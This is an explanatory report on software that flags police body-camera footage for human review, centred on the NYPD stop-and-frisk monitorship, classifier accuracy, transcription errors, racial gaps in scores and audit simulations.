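# Police oversight in which AI flags body-camera footage and humans decide outcomes

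## What is the arrangement, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Most American police officers now wear body cameras, which record their encounters with the public and together produce far more video than departments can watch. Some departments have bought or tested software that scans the recordings and flags those that may show misconduct, such as abusive language, improper use of force or a detention the officer never reported. A flag means only that a person should look at the recording. A supervisor, an auditor or an outside body then watches it and determines what happened and whether the officer broke a rule. Someone with authority over the officer decides the outcome, which may be no action, brief instruction, retraining or discipline.

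### The backlog

Axon, the largest American supplier of police cameras and of cloud storage for their video, held around 6 terabytes of footage in 2016. By early 2024 it held more than 100 petabytes, which ProPublica equated to more than 5,000 years of high-definition video. The share that anyone watches is less certain. Truleo's *Findlay Police Leads the State with 100% Body Camera Review* (2024), a press release from a company that sells review software, puts it at under 1% at most US agencies. Truleo has a commercial interest in the backlog appearing large, but Michigan Public's news report *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024) also says that nobody ever watches the vast majority of the footage.

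The firmest figures come from the New York Police Department (NYPD), the country's largest, where a federal court appointed an independent monitor (the Monitor) to oversee reform of street stops. The NYPD Monitor's *Stanford Study of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (2026), which four researchers affiliated with Stanford University wrote for the court, reports that officers recorded about 4.7 million videos of investigative encounters in 2023. The Monitor's team audits about 575 encounters a quarter: 300 reported stops, 50 stops on public housing property and 225 other investigative encounters. That is 2,300 a year, or one encounter for every 2,000 or so recordings. The share of footage audited is somewhat higher, because one encounter often produces several recordings. The department also reviews videos in internal compliance meetings, but *Using Natural Language Processing and Machine Learning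 to Analyze Investigative Encounters*, by Voigt, Camp and colleagues, puts the number of videos covered by the quarterly audits and these meetings at a few hundred.

The NYPD also audits paperwork, and on a larger scale. Its Quality Assurance Section reviewed 2,098 stop reports in the last quarter of 2025, according to *Monitor's Thirty-Second Report* (NYPD Monitor, 2026). But these audits cover only the stops that officers reported.

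### The New York case

The court's involvement began with *Floyd v. City of New York*, in which a federal district court held in August 2013 that the NYPD's stop-and-frisk practices violated the Constitution. It found that officers stopped people without the reasonable suspicion the Fourth Amendment requires, and that the city was liable for a pattern of racial profiling, which violates the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. The court ordered changes to training, documentation and supervision, required body-worn cameras, and created the post of Monitor, now held by the lawyer Mylan Denerstein. The Monitor measures compliance and reports to the judge, while the department remains responsible for disciplining individual officers.

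Much of the Monitor's work turns on a classification from *People v. De Bour*, a 1976 decision of New York's highest court, which sorts encounters into four levels by how much suspicion the officer needs:

- Level 1 is a request for information. The officer needs an objective, credible reason to approach.
- Level 2 allows accusatory questions and requires a "founded suspicion" of criminality, which is more than a hunch. The person may still walk away.
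- Level 3 is a stop, often called a Terry stop after a 1968 Supreme Court case. The officer detains the person and needs reasonable suspicion that this particular person has committed, is committing or is about to commit a crime.
- Level 4 is an arrest or a summons, and requires probable cause.

The most important distinction here is between Level 2 encounters, where the person is free to leave, and Level 3 encounters, where the person is not. Officers label their own recordings with a level, and they must fill in a stop report for a Level 3 encounter. If an officer detains someone but labels the recording Level 2, the stop is undocumented and appears in the paperwork as a casual conversation.

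On 6 October 2026 the NYPD Monitor estimated that officers failed to report more than 5,500 stops properly in 2025, or 18% of all stops. These stops also appear less likely to be lawful. The Monitor judged 91% of reported stops lawful in the last quarter of 2025, but an earlier audit, cited in a Stanford-affiliated paper, found rates as low as 17% among stops that officers had labelled Level 2 in 2023. The years differ and the samples are small, but neither easily explains so large a gap.

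Finding such stops by chance is slow. In one part of the court's research programme, retired New York judges watched a sample of encounters from 2022 that officers had labelled as low-level, and found that 3% involved a stop. At that rate, a reviewer who picks low-level recordings at random watches about 33 for each hidden stop. The Monitor's audit for underreporting in the last quarter of 2025 found 38 stops, 7 of which officers had not reported.

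### How reviewers chose footage before software

*Rethinking Response Part Two*, by the Policing Project, a research centre at New York University's law school, describes how police usually review footage. Many agencies look at it only after certain incidents, such as an arrest. Some supervisors also make random checks, but these often cover a limited number of videos a month. Complaints against officers can also prompt a review. At New York's Civilian Complaint Review Board, investigators watch the recordings relevant to their cases.

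Selecting footage by complaint or incident depends on somebody already knowing that there is something to see. A person whom an officer detains for five minutes and releases may never complain, and there is no arrest to prompt a review. Random checks reach some of these encounters, though very few, and are the only one of these methods that gives a fair estimate of how common a problem is.

The NYPD has a more deliberate form of manual review. Since January 2024 it has held ComplianceStat meetings, at which department leaders question commanders about their units' stops, frisks and searches. Before each meeting, the Patrol Services Bureau watches footage and compares it with the paperwork. The NYPD Monitor's *2025 End of Year Report* (2026) describes the bureau's review of the Brooklyn South patrol borough for a December 2024 meeting. Staff found missing stop reports and consent-to-search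 forms, and with one exception the officers in the undocumented stops belonged to specialised Public Safety or Neighborhood Safety Teams. The command then removed a member from a special team in only one instance, and the Monitor called its response insufficient. Although a shortage of viewing time does limit oversight, faster searching would not have helped in Brooklyn South, because the manual review had already identified the problem and the units responsible.

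### The chain from recording to appeal

The arrangement has eight steps. An officer's camera records an encounter, speech-recognition software transcribes the audio, and a second program scores the transcript. In the New York study, this program was a statistical model trained on encounters that retired judges and the Monitor's experts had already classified. For each new encounter, it estimated the probability that the person was detained. In Truleo's commercial product, supervisors instead choose from a menu of behaviours to look for, such as profanity, interrupting people, using force or muting the camera. The software flags an encounter if it scores high or contains a chosen behaviour.

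The software has no further role after it flags a recording. A reviewer watches the recording, reads any related reports and makes a finding. The outcome depends on the finding, and the officer may be able to appeal it under the department's rules or the union contract. The table compares this arrangement with the two alternatives, review without software and a system in which the score itself triggers the penalty.

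| Step | Manual review | AI flag, human decision | Automatic punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Officer's camera | Officer's camera | Officer's camera |
| Transcript | Usually none | Software | Software |
| Score | None | Software | Software |
| Flag | A person picks the recording | Software | Software |
| Viewing | Person | Person | Nobody |
| Finding | Person | Person | Software |
| Outcome | Person | Person | Software |
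| Appeal | Person | Person | Person, if the officer contests it |

The table includes automatic punishment for contrast. The people who build these tools have a human review what the AI flags. Jonathan Wender, a former police officer who founded the software company Polis Solutions, told ProPublica that when his product picks out an interaction, "A human being needs to look." In Vital City's *Use AI to Analyze Body-Worn Camera Footage*, the New York researchers accept that their models will produce plenty of false alarms and misses, and say the purpose is to narrow the pool of footage that people must review by hand. Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* (2026) supports this caution, reporting that the models Princeton researchers tested failed in one case out of four to identify basic details, such as whether an officer had handcuffed someone or drawn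 a gun.

In daily use, the steps can merge. When Nishant Joshi, the police chief of Alameda, California, showed a reporter how he uses Truleo, he opened the software's assessment of a recent traffic stop, which credited the officer with a "high degree of professionalism", and read out its summary of the reasons. He also sends officers compliments through the system. A chief who works this way can form a view of an officer from the score and summary without watching the footage. This does little harm when the result is praise, but treating a low score the same way would move the arrangement much closer to the right-hand column of the table, regardless of the written policy.

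### The tools and who uses them

Truleo, a Chicago company, has the longest public record of sales to police departments. Its software analyses the audio of body-camera video and rates officers' professionalism. In Vallejo, California, the contract called for regular reports on the highest- and lowest-scoring interactions, according to Open Vallejo's *Under union pressure, Vallejo police chief ends body camera analysis* (2023). Truleo said about 30 agencies used the product in 2024, including the NYPD, which had signed up for a pilot in October 2023. Alameda paid $36,000 a year and Paterson, New Jersey, around $50,000, while Aurora, Colorado, had a one-year contract for $250,000.

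Several of these customers have left. Seattle and Vallejo cancelled in 2023 after their police unions objected. Aurora let its contract lapse, according to *Unprofessionalism declined when Colo. PD used AI to review bodycams*, an article on the trade site Officer.com. Truleo is still in business. In July 2026 The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* named it alongside Axon and Motorola Solutions as a major supplier of AI tools to police. But it has also moved into other work. *AI in Policing*, a press release on the trade site Police1, lists Truleo among the tools that draft officers' reports from camera footage. The company's presence in the market is therefore weak evidence that departments still use its product to check on their officers, and it is unclear whether the NYPD kept it after the pilot.

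Polis Solutions, a Dallas company, sells TrustStat, which analyzes speech and also uses image processing to try to read body movements and facial expressions. TrustStat grew out of a Pentagon research project on how soldiers could keep encounters with strangers from escalating. ProPublica listed police in Dallas, St. Petersburg in Florida, Kinston in North Carolina and Alliance in Nebraska as customers in early 2024. Whether they are still customers in 2026 is unconfirmed.

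The other well-known projects are research. In Los Angeles, the Everyday Respect Project at the University of Southern California (USC) began with stakeholder research and then had people rate how officers treat drivers. LAist reported that the team had analysed 1,000 random traffic stops, about as many as the police department makes in a day, and was using the results to train a model. In December 2025 the Everyday Respect Project (2025) presented results from the human ratings to the city's police commissioners and listed AI modelling under "next steps". USC Dornsife, the college that houses the project, says the analysis does not identify officers or drivers. A supervisor therefore could not use it to follow up on anyone, and Los Angeles counts as a user only in a loose sense.

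Washington State University's Complex Social Interactions Lab reverses the usual order. About 50 student reviewers first watch the video and record details such as whether the officer explained the reason for a stop. The lab then uses machine learning to look for links between those details and how the encounter ended. By early 2024 it had covered more than 30,000 hours of footage and was working with ten agencies.

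The Stanford-affiliated group has worked at the largest scale, with more than 1.3 million videos from two large California cities. Its New York study used far fewer, with 2,858 encounters for the part on hidden stops, and tested the models on encounters that experts had already judged. In that study, which the NYPD Monitor filed in April 2026, the group presented software-ranked review as something the department could adopt. It described the Patrol Services Bureau as sampling videos from categories such as "Level 1 encounter" and "Level 2 encounter". The best-documented case of AI flagging in American policing is therefore a trial on past audits, so evidence about how supervisors behave when using such a tool has to come from elsewhere.

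### Early intervention systems

Long before departments had software that flagged recordings, they used early intervention systems to flag officers. These systems count complaints, adverse findings and other entries in an officer's file, and alert managers when the total crosses a threshold. In 2020, the court in *Floyd* ordered the NYPD to build one. The NYPD Monitor's *26th Monitor Report* (2025) describes it as "a type of 'early warning system'" in which an Early Intervention Committee reviews officers who cross set thresholds and is supposed to correct their behaviour before misconduct escalates. In earlier reports, the Monitor had judged it ineffective at changing officers' behaviour.

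Early intervention systems score an officer, using records that exist because somebody complained, sued or made a finding. Footage flagging scores a single recording, so it can pick up encounters that early intervention misses because nobody filed anything about them, such as an undocumented stop that drew no complaint.

They can be joined, though. Joshi calls Truleo an early warning system, and the New York researchers suggest that patterns in an officer's language could feed the NYPD's early intervention programme before any complaint or adverse court ruling. Once a department adds up flags by officer, a reviewer who watches and clears one recording has dealt with only part of what the software has put on that officer's record. The total may include many flags on footage that no one has watched.

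## How does software choose what to flag, and how often is it wrong?

How much weight a flag deserves depends on how the software produced it. Some products search for behaviours on a list that the department selects. The New York researchers trained statistical models on encounters that legal experts had judged. Newer systems give the video and sound to a general-purpose AI model. Researchers have measured errors most carefully for the trained statistical models. They know much less about the list-based products, which are the ones police departments have bought.

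### Lists of behaviours

Some of the behaviours Truleo offers to detect are harder to identify from audio than others. Finding profanity takes little more than a word search, provided the transcript is accurate and the software attributes the words to the right speaker. To detect an interruption, the software must identify when one speaker's turn ends and another's begins. Force leaves only indirect traces in the audio, such as shouted commands or an officer's later description of it. Muting the camera leaves an obvious gap, but the gap doesn't show why the officer muted it.

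There is little independent evidence on how often these products make mistakes. *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, a civil liberties evaluation of Truleo in the Cardozo Law Review, recommends that policymakers require independent testing of the claimed benefits. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) describes a system for analysing body-camera audio that two US departments used routinely, although nobody had assessed its accuracy.

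The New York research contains a small, fully documented example of the same technique. The study that Denerstein (2026) filed with the court in April includes a section on consent searches, in which an officer without other legal grounds asks permission to search someone. Voigt, Camp and their co-authors searched the transcripts of 1,770 stops from 2023 in which officers had recorded that they asked for consent, looking for particular words. "Search" appeared in 46.0% of these stops and "consent" in 12.7%. Officers often made vaguer requests, such as "can I check" (36.7%) or "do you mind" (16.8%).

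People say "check" and "mind" for many reasons, so the program needed more than a single word to identify those requests. It counted "check" only if "mind" came before it, or if "I" or "we" came before it and a term such as "you", "pocket" or "waistband" came after. Voigt and colleagues then read 20 matches for each word and found that every one was a request. That is encouraging, but a program with a false-alarm rate above 10% could still get 20 out of 20 right. Reading the matches also can't show how many requests the program missed, and the researchers acknowledge that its strict rules may miss some.

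A reviewer can easily see why a list produced a flag, and can quickly dismiss the flag if the reason is silly. But a list finds only what somebody thought to put on it. Lists are poorly suited to finding undocumented stops because no single word turns a conversation into a detention.

### Classifiers trained on expert judgements

For those stops, the researchers trained software on two sets of examples to identify the relevant words. Retired New York judges had reviewed the first set, a sample from March to May 2022 with 1,702 usable encounters. Two experts on the Monitor's team had reviewed the second, which consisted of 400 recordings a year from 2022 to 2024 that officers had labelled Level 2. The experts judged that 216 of the 1,156 usable recordings, or 18.7%, showed a stop.

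Axon's transcription service, which uses speech recognition from the company Rev.ai, first turned the audio into text. The researchers then converted each transcript into a row of numbers, one for each of the 5,000 most common words, two-word phrases and three-word phrases in the collection. They weighted these by a standard measure called tf-idf, which in its basic form is

weight = (frequency of the phrase in this transcript) × log(number of transcripts ÷ number containing the phrase)

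A phrase counts for more if it is frequent in one transcript and rare in the others. This representation discards most of the order of the conversation, so it records that somebody said "put your hands" but not what led up to it.

The model that performed best overall was a linear support vector machine. It learns a weight for every phrase and adds up the weighted values to get a score, *s*. Encounters above a boundary count as stops and those below it as low-level encounters, and training places the boundary so as to separate the two groups of examples as widely as possible. The score is not yet a probability. A further step, called calibration, converts it with an S-shaped curve:

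*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*As* + *B*))

The program sets *A* and *B* by comparing scores with the experts' labels. If calibration is good, about six in ten of the encounters with a probability near 60% are stops. Voigt and colleagues found the probabilities for stops slightly overconfident but good enough to be useful in audits. The probabilities for unconstitutional stops were less well calibrated.

To measure accuracy, the researchers trained each model on 80% of the examples and tested it on the other 20%, repeating this five times so that every example was tested once. They also balanced the data by randomly discarding examples from the larger group, so that guessing would score 50%. Without this step, a model that labelled everything a stop would have scored 75% on the judges' sample.

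| What the model had to separate | Sample | Support vector machine | Other three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly documented stops from low-level encounters | Judges | 91.0% | 86.2–89.8% |
| Undocumented stops from real low-level encounters | Monitor's team | 72.9% | 68.2–72.2% |
| All stops from all low-level encounters | Both | 81.7% | 79.0–81.8% |
| Unconstitutional stops from lawful stops | Judges | 71.6% | 65.8–70.2% |

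Of the other three models, one used decision trees and two were small language models, DistilBERT and ModernBERT, which the researchers adapted to the task. The language models had already learned from vast amounts of text, but they did not beat the simpler methods. The simpler methods also let the researchers see which phrases influenced a score.

The 91.0% figure is the least relevant to oversight, because it covers encounters that officers had labelled correctly. Accuracy falls to 72.9% for undocumented stops, which are what an auditor wants to find. This may be because officers who don't report a stop also leave out the formal language that makes it easy to recognise. In documented stops, people tend to mention "the reason" for the stop and whether someone is "free to go". Neither phrase is among the models' top predictors of an undocumented stop, which include "check", "you don't mind",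 "nothing on me" and "got the wrong".

The 72.9% accuracy comes from a test with equal numbers of stops and non-stops, so the share of flags that are right could be much lower where stops are less common. Among 1,000 recordings like those the Monitor's team audited, 187 would be undocumented stops. If the model is equally accurate on stops and non-stops, it would flag about 136 of these and miss 51. It would also flag about 220 of the 813 encounters that were not stops, so roughly six flags in ten would be false alarms. The proportion would be higher still in the judges' low-level encounters, where only 3% involved a stop. A department can lower it by reviewing only the recordings with the highest scores, but it would then miss more stops.

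The probabilities also depend on the share of stops in the combined sample, which was about half. Where stops are much rarer, a score of 60% would overstate the chance that a recording shows one, unless the department recalibrated the model on that footage. The order of the scores could still be useful for deciding what to watch first.

Some stops are hard to identify from words alone, however good the model is. Several officers can surround someone so that no reasonable person would feel free to leave, without anyone saying anything unusual. An officer may switch the camera on late and miss the first moments. For the judges' sample, the researchers also used only the recording that best captured each encounter's conversation, even when several officers had been filming.

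### Errors in the transcripts

The classifier scores the transcript rather than the audio, so transcription errors carry over into the score. Voigt and colleagues measured these errors by comparing automatic transcripts with 341 that professional transcribers had corrected by hand. They calculated the word error rate, which is the number of words the software replaced, inserted or left out, divided by the number of words in the corrected version. The average was 0.31, or about 31 errors for every 100 words spoken.

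The software was worse at identifying who was speaking. The usual measure, the diarization error rate, is the time during which the software missed speech, detected speech that was not there, or confused one speaker with another, divided by the total speaking time. A perfect transcript scores 0. The transcripts averaged 0.706, a level of performance the researchers called "largely unusable".

The researchers tried to recover some of the lost information with a separate model that guesses from the words whether an officer is speaking. In a check of 100 instances, it was right 91.3% of the time when it attributed speech to an officer, but it found only 60.9% of what officers had said. Most of the analyses therefore ignored who was speaking. "What the fuck" appears among the top predictors of an undocumented stop, and the researchers think civilians probably said it. Ignoring the speaker works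 in a model of the whole encounter, since people detained against their will often protest. It would be a serious mistake in a tool that rates an officer's professionalism, because a civilian's swearing could count against the officer.

Better transcripts seem to help, though part of the gain may come from easier cases. The classifier for all stops was 87.6% accurate on the hand-corrected transcripts and 81.2% accurate on the automatic ones, so its error rate was about a third lower on the corrected ones. But all the hand-corrected transcripts came from the judges' sample, which had many easily recognised documented stops, while the automatic group included the whole of the Monitor team's more difficult sample. Running the model on both versions of the same 341 transcripts would be a cleaner test.

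The researchers had planned to correct most or all of the transcripts, but they could not agree with the NYPD on how to secure the audio and video outside Axon's Evidence.com platform. The transcribers therefore had to work inside it, and many found this so difficult that they left the project. The obstacle to better training data was partly administrative, so a department working with its own footage might not face it.

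### Models that read the video

A model that processes video could in principle catch what a transcript leaves out, such as a drawn gun or a blocked path. *OmniEye* (Keita, Srbinovska and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built by researchers with the police department in Rochester, New York. The system divides footage into 30-second windows, and one AI model processes the video and audio of each window together. The system stores the results in a searchable database. When an officer asks a question, it retrieves the windows likely to be relevant and must run the model on them again before it can cite them in an answer.

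The Princeton work tested how well general-purpose models recognize events in such footage. *EgoPolice* (Gonzalez Saez-Diez, Chung and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, a standard test set for comparing models. According to Princeton Engineering, it draws on 185 hours of publicly available video from departments in three states and Washington, D.C. Thirty-three students labeled clips lasting one second, ten seconds or a minute, marking whether an officer ran, handcuffed someone, drew a weapon or gave medical aid.

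The team then ran 12 models on the benchmark. On one-minute clips, the best identified what was happening about 77% of the time and the worst 11%. Olga Russakovsky, the lead researcher, attributes the errors to training on staged, well-lit video. Body-camera footage is grainy and blurred, and the camera moves with the officer. The models included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both released in 2025, so newer models may do better. The researchers did not test the specialised products sold to police.

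Chung told Princeton Engineering that even 95% accuracy would be too low for real-world use. That standard is sensible for software whose output goes straight into a record. If a person watches every flagged clip, a false alarm mainly wastes the reviewer's time. Missing a gun is more serious, because nobody then watches the clip. Overall accuracy does not distinguish between these errors, so a department would need to know the rate of false alarms and the rate of misses for each action before deciding whether the tool was good enough.

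Mustafa and Husain, of the University of Surrey in England, tested whether recordings support each event that more recent models report. They used 27 publicly released British recordings, totalling 118 minutes, and 16 types of event, such as handcuffing, Taser use and roadside searches. They compared their own system, which combines several models, with three AI models from 2026 that accept video and sound together. Another AI model, which was not being tested, judged whether the footage supported each reported event. It agreed with human labels on 96 of 100 events, and accepted one of the 25 events that people had classed as unsupported.

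| System | Reported events without support | Utterances given to the right speaker | Word error rate | Event F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrey's combined system | 13.6% | 72.3% | 5.7% | 63.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.2% | 69.2% | 7.9% | 60.6 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 21.7% | 63.8% | 12.5% | 52.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 29.5% | 52.4% | 13.7% | 49.7 |

Event F1 combines the share of reported events that are correct with the share of real events that the system finds, and 100 is a perfect score. A reported event counted as correct if it was of the right type and overlapped sufficiently in time with the real one. Even for the best system, the recording did not support about one in seven reported events. On the three recordings dominated by shouting or crowd noise, F1 fell to between 37.8 and 49.7. Officers may well be using force in those conditions, so the systems may be weakest on some of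 the most important footage.

The word error rates are far below New York's 31%, but the comparison is rough. News outlets had published 24 of the 27 recordings, often after editing them, and a speech-recognition program had written the first draft of the reference transcripts. Surrey's system got about 94% of the words right but still attributed 27.7% of the utterances to the wrong speaker, so better speech recognition does not by itself ensure that software identifies speakers correctly.

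Mustafa and Husain call the test a pilot and give no confidence intervals. They ran each system once, and the hosted models may have encountered the recordings, or news stories about them, during training. The ranking is weak evidence that their own system is better than Gemini, because they designed the test and the margins are small. But all four systems made substantial errors, and the researchers conclude that a person would need to check the footage to verify every output that enters a record. No police force has used their system to review video.

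### Whose judgement the labels encode

All these accuracy figures compare the software's answer with a human's, which is assumed to be correct. Close viewing is usually enough to tell whether an officer handcuffed someone, but whether the person was free to leave is a legal judgement, and qualified people who watch the same recording can disagree.

In the New York judges' sample, two retired judges reviewed each encounter and a third decided if they disagreed. Among the low-level encounters, about 8% needed the third judge, while the panel found a stop in only 3%. The classifier learned only from the final answer, so an encounter that split the panel two to one carried the same weight in training as one on which the first two judges agreed.

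This also limits what an accuracy score can show. If the panel split on an encounter and the model's output differs from the majority's label, the output may be a mistake, or it may match the judgment of the outvoted judge. A department could keep the individual votes and train the model to predict how divided a panel would be. Recordings with a predicted split would be good candidates for a more experienced reviewer.

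The Monitor's team supplied the other labels and may have applied a different standard from the judges. If the two groups distinguish Level 2 from Level 3 differently, a model trained on both sets of labels learns a mix of the two standards that neither group would endorse. The NYPD also sometimes disagrees with the Monitor's team, although Voigt and colleagues describe their agreement rates as high. A police department that retrained the model on its own supervisors' decisions would change the standard again. If those supervisors tended to approve unlawful stops, the software would learn not to flag such stops.

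The researchers also had to simplify some of the labels. The judges assessed each person in an encounter separately, but the software cannot reliably identify which person an officer is addressing, so the researchers counted the whole encounter as a stop if the officers stopped anyone in it. Even when a flag is correct, the reviewer may still have to work out which of several people the officers detained.

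Respect is harder to label than the legality of a stop. Judges who disagree about a stop can at least apply the same legal test, such as *De Bour*, but there is no shared test for rudeness. The Everyday Respect Project in Los Angeles relies on people's ratings of how officers treat drivers. A former officer may hear a brisk instruction as ordinary caution, while someone whom police have often stopped may hear contempt. Averaging their ratings would hide this disagreement, and the score would depend on how many people of each kind the project had recruited.

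Software can also introduce errors into the labels. In the Surrey test, two AI models proposed the events and two people then corrected the proposals. Mustafa and Husain warn that this can bias the annotators toward the models' proposals and leave out events that neither model suggested. If an event is missing from the labels, a tested system that also overlooks it is not counted as having missed it.

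### Racial differences in the scores

The New York classifiers gave higher stop probabilities to low-level encounters with Black and Hispanic civilians than to those with White civilians and people of other races. The gap ranged from 5 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model and the group. For the model trained on both samples, the gap was 10.3 points for Black civilians and 9.0 for Hispanic civilians after the researchers adjusted for gender, borough and local crime.

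Experts had also classed these encounters as low-level, so a score high enough to produce a flag would count as a false alarm. The gap is still meaningful because the legal categories divide a continuum, and an officer can give a series of commands without the encounter becoming a detention. Voigt and colleagues read the higher scores as a sign that these encounters unfolded more like stops, but they note that the language does not prove a seizure or an intent to discriminate.

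Simpler counts support the view that officers' conduct differs by the civilian's race or ethnicity. In the consent-search data, commands were about 20% more frequent in searches of Black and Hispanic civilians. Officers made "do you mind" requests in 20.6% of these encounters with Black civilians, compared with 15.3% for everyone else. Neither comparison relies on the stop classifier. An earlier study of nearly 1,000 traffic stops (Voigt and others, 2017) found that officers spoke less respectfully to Black people.

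The model could also have produced some of the gap. About 57% of the encounters with Black civilians in the data were stops, compared with 30% of those with White civilians and people of other races. A classifier trained on this data could learn to associate features of Black New Yorkers' speech with stops, and then give higher scores to any encounter with those features. The two explanations are hard to separate. For example, "ain't got nothing", one of the top predictors of an undocumented stop, is a natural reply to an officer who wants to search you, but its grammar is also more common in some communities than in others.

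The researchers tested for this by training a new model only on encounters with Black civilians. A feature of speech that everyone in that group shares cannot help separate stops from low-level encounters, so training would not lead the model to rely on it. The gap remained, at 6.8 points for Black civilians and 6.9 for Hispanic civilians, which is good evidence that race-linked language does not explain the whole gap. The gap was smaller than the original model's, so such language may explain some of it, but the new model also had fewer training examples.

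The same check gave a similar result for the model of unconstitutional stops. Among undocumented stops, the model's estimates of illegality had been 22.2 points higher for Black civilians and 16.6 points higher for Hispanic civilians after adjustment. When the researchers trained it only on encounters with Black civilians, the differences were 14.9 and 12.5 points.

This test could miss other sources of error. People within a racial group do not all speak alike, and those who live where police make more stops may share words and accents that the model can still pick up. Some phrases the model learned, such as "apartment", "the park" and "in the building", seem to describe places more than conduct. Earlier research cited by Mustafa and Husain also found that speech recognition makes more mistakes for some groups of speakers than for others. Their own test cannot measure this difference because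 they chose not to label the race of anyone in the footage.

If officers' conduct explains the gap, the software directs reviewers to encounters that deserve attention. If model error explains it, officers who work in mostly Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods will collect more false flags than colleagues who behave the same way elsewhere. Model error would also lead to missed flags. Voigt and colleagues found a cluster of stops of White civilians and people of other races in which the language resembled that of low-level encounters, and a reviewer who relied on the scores would tend to overlook these stops.

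Both explanations are probably partly true, and a department could estimate how much each contributes before using the scores. It could have reviewers judge recordings with the same score, without seeing that score, and compare the share that were really stops in each racial group. If a smaller share of the recordings scored at 60% were real stops for Black civilians than for White civilians, the model would be overestimating the probability for Black civilians. Scoring hand-corrected transcripts of the same recordings would then show how much of the difference came from speech recognition.

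## How should the work be divided between software and reviewers?

Software that makes this many mistakes is unreliable for judging misconduct, but it may still rank recordings usefully. A department could have reviewers start with the highest-scoring recordings and stop when they run out of time. In their study for the NYPD Monitor, Voigt and colleagues simulated this approach on recordings that experts had already audited. Their results are the best available evidence on how much viewing it would save.

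### The audit simulation

The researchers used the Monitor team's random sample of 1,156 Level 2 recordings, of which 216 (18.7%) showed an undocumented stop. They ranked the recordings by the model's probability of a stop, scoring each one with a version of the model trained without it. They then counted how many stops an auditor would have found while working down the list.

About 109 of the first 300 recordings (36.3%) were hits, which is half of all the hits. An auditor who picked 300 recordings at random would expect to find about 56.

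*AI for Research*, the team's web summary, describes this as finding half the stops with "only one-quarter of the review effort". That compares 300 recordings with the full 1,156, but an auditor who watched all 1,156 would have found all 216 stops. To find 109 by random selection, the auditor would need to watch

109 ÷ 0.187 ≈ 580 recordings

On a like-for-like comparison, then, the ranking saves about half the viewing.

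The saving is greater near the top of the list. Voigt and colleagues report that an auditor could find about 30% of the stops at a hit rate near 50%, which works out to roughly 65 stops in 130 recordings. The rest of the table is calculated from that figure and the totals.

| Part of the ranked list | Recordings | Undocumented stops | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | about 130 | about 65 | about 50% |
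| Next | about 170 | about 44 | about 26% |
| Remainder | 856 | about 107 | 12.5% |
| Whole sample | 1,156 | 216 | 18.7% |

One in eight of the 856 unwatched recordings still showed an undocumented stop. A department that treated everything below the cut-off as clean would miss as many stops as it found. The researchers suspect that many of these stops depended on things a transcript leaves out, and they advise against relying on the ranking alone.

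The simulation counted recordings rather than hours. If high-scoring encounters tend to be longer or harder to judge, halving the number of recordings would save less than half the time. *How To Deploy AI To Improve Policing in New York* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) cautions that a randomised experiment found no time saving from Draft One, software that drafts police reports from camera audio, although its maker, Axon, says it halves the time officers spend writing them. According to R Street Institute's *How Sheriffs Can Get Body Camera AI Right* (2026), checking the output took up whatever time officers saved on drafting.

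Random selection is also a weak baseline, because auditors already know which units leave more stops undocumented. In the Monitor's 2023 sample, officers in Neighborhood Safety Teams documented 46.7% of their stops and those in Public Safety Teams 47.1%, compared with 65.8% for patrol officers. Auditors could draw more recordings from those teams without any software. The researchers did not compare their ranking with this simple rule, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on the model. Ranking recordings within each type of unit would be a good test.

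### The effect of the base rate

The simulation used a pool in which nearly one recording in five showed a stop. The hit rate falls as stops become rarer:

hit rate = (*c* × *b*) ÷ (*c* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

Here *b* is the base rate, *c* is the share of problem recordings that the software flags, and *f* is the share of good recordings that it flags. Suppose again that a tool flags 73% of problem recordings and clears 73% of good ones, so *f* is 27%.

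| Base rate | Flags per 1,000 recordings | Hit rate | Flagged recordings watched per problem found | Random recordings watched per problem found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18.7% | 356 | 38% | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| 3% | 284 | 8% | 13 | 33 |
| 1% | 275 | 3% | 38 | 100 |

At a base rate of 3%, twelve out of thirteen flags are false alarms. The tool is still useful, and its advantage over random selection is larger than at 18.7%. But the reviewers' job would be very different, because they would spend most of their time on officers who had done nothing wrong. A supervisor who assumed that a flag probably meant misconduct would usually be wrong.

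A department therefore needs to know the base rate in its own footage, which is uncertain even in New York. The Monitor team's 18.7% covers only Level 2 recordings, while the retired judges' 3% also covers Level 1. The more recent *Compliance Snapshot of NYPD's Stop, Frisk, and Search Practices* (Denerstein, 2026) reports the seven unreported stops in the audit for the last quarter of 2025. The Monitor usually checks 225 recordings for this audit, and if it did so that quarter, the rate was also about 3%.

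### The claim about the top 3%

Voigt and colleagues expect the ranking to do better across all of the NYPD's footage than it did in the simulation. Part of their reasoning is sound. In 2025, officers labelled about 183,000 recordings a month as low-level encounters. A team with time for 300 of these could review only the top 0.2%, whose scores would be much more extreme than those in a sample of 1,156.

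They suggest that roughly the top 3% of recordings would have a hit rate near 100%. That would give auditors 5,490 recordings a month that very probably showed undocumented stops. They call this a rough estimate because it rests on only seven stops, all at the very top of the list.

The estimate also appears to contain a mistake. Seven is 3% of the 216 undocumented stops, but 0.6% of the 1,156 recordings. The top 3% of recordings would be the first 35, and the researchers do not give a hit rate for those. Applying 0.6% to 183,000 recordings gives about 1,100 a month, a fifth of the published figure.

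Two comparisons suggest that 5,490 a month is much too high. If 3% of low-level recordings show a stop, as in the judges' sample, the monthly pool contains only about 5,490 such recordings, and the model would have to find every one without a false alarm. That rate also comes to about 66,000 a year, whereas the Monitor has since estimated that officers failed to report about 5,500 stops properly in all of 2025. Several cameras may record the same stop, but rarely the twelve needed to explain the difference. If the Monitor's estimate is about right, the base rate may even be below 1%.

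The corrected figure of 1,100 is also too optimistic if stops are rarer across the city than in the sample. None of the 940 recordings without a stop scored as high as the top seven. By a standard rule of thumb, zero cases in 940 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 940, or 0.3%. At a 3% base rate, about 177,500 of the monthly recordings would not show a stop, and up to 570 of these could score in the top band. That band would also contain about 180 real stops, so the share of its recordings that show a stop could be anywhere from about 25% to nearly 100%.

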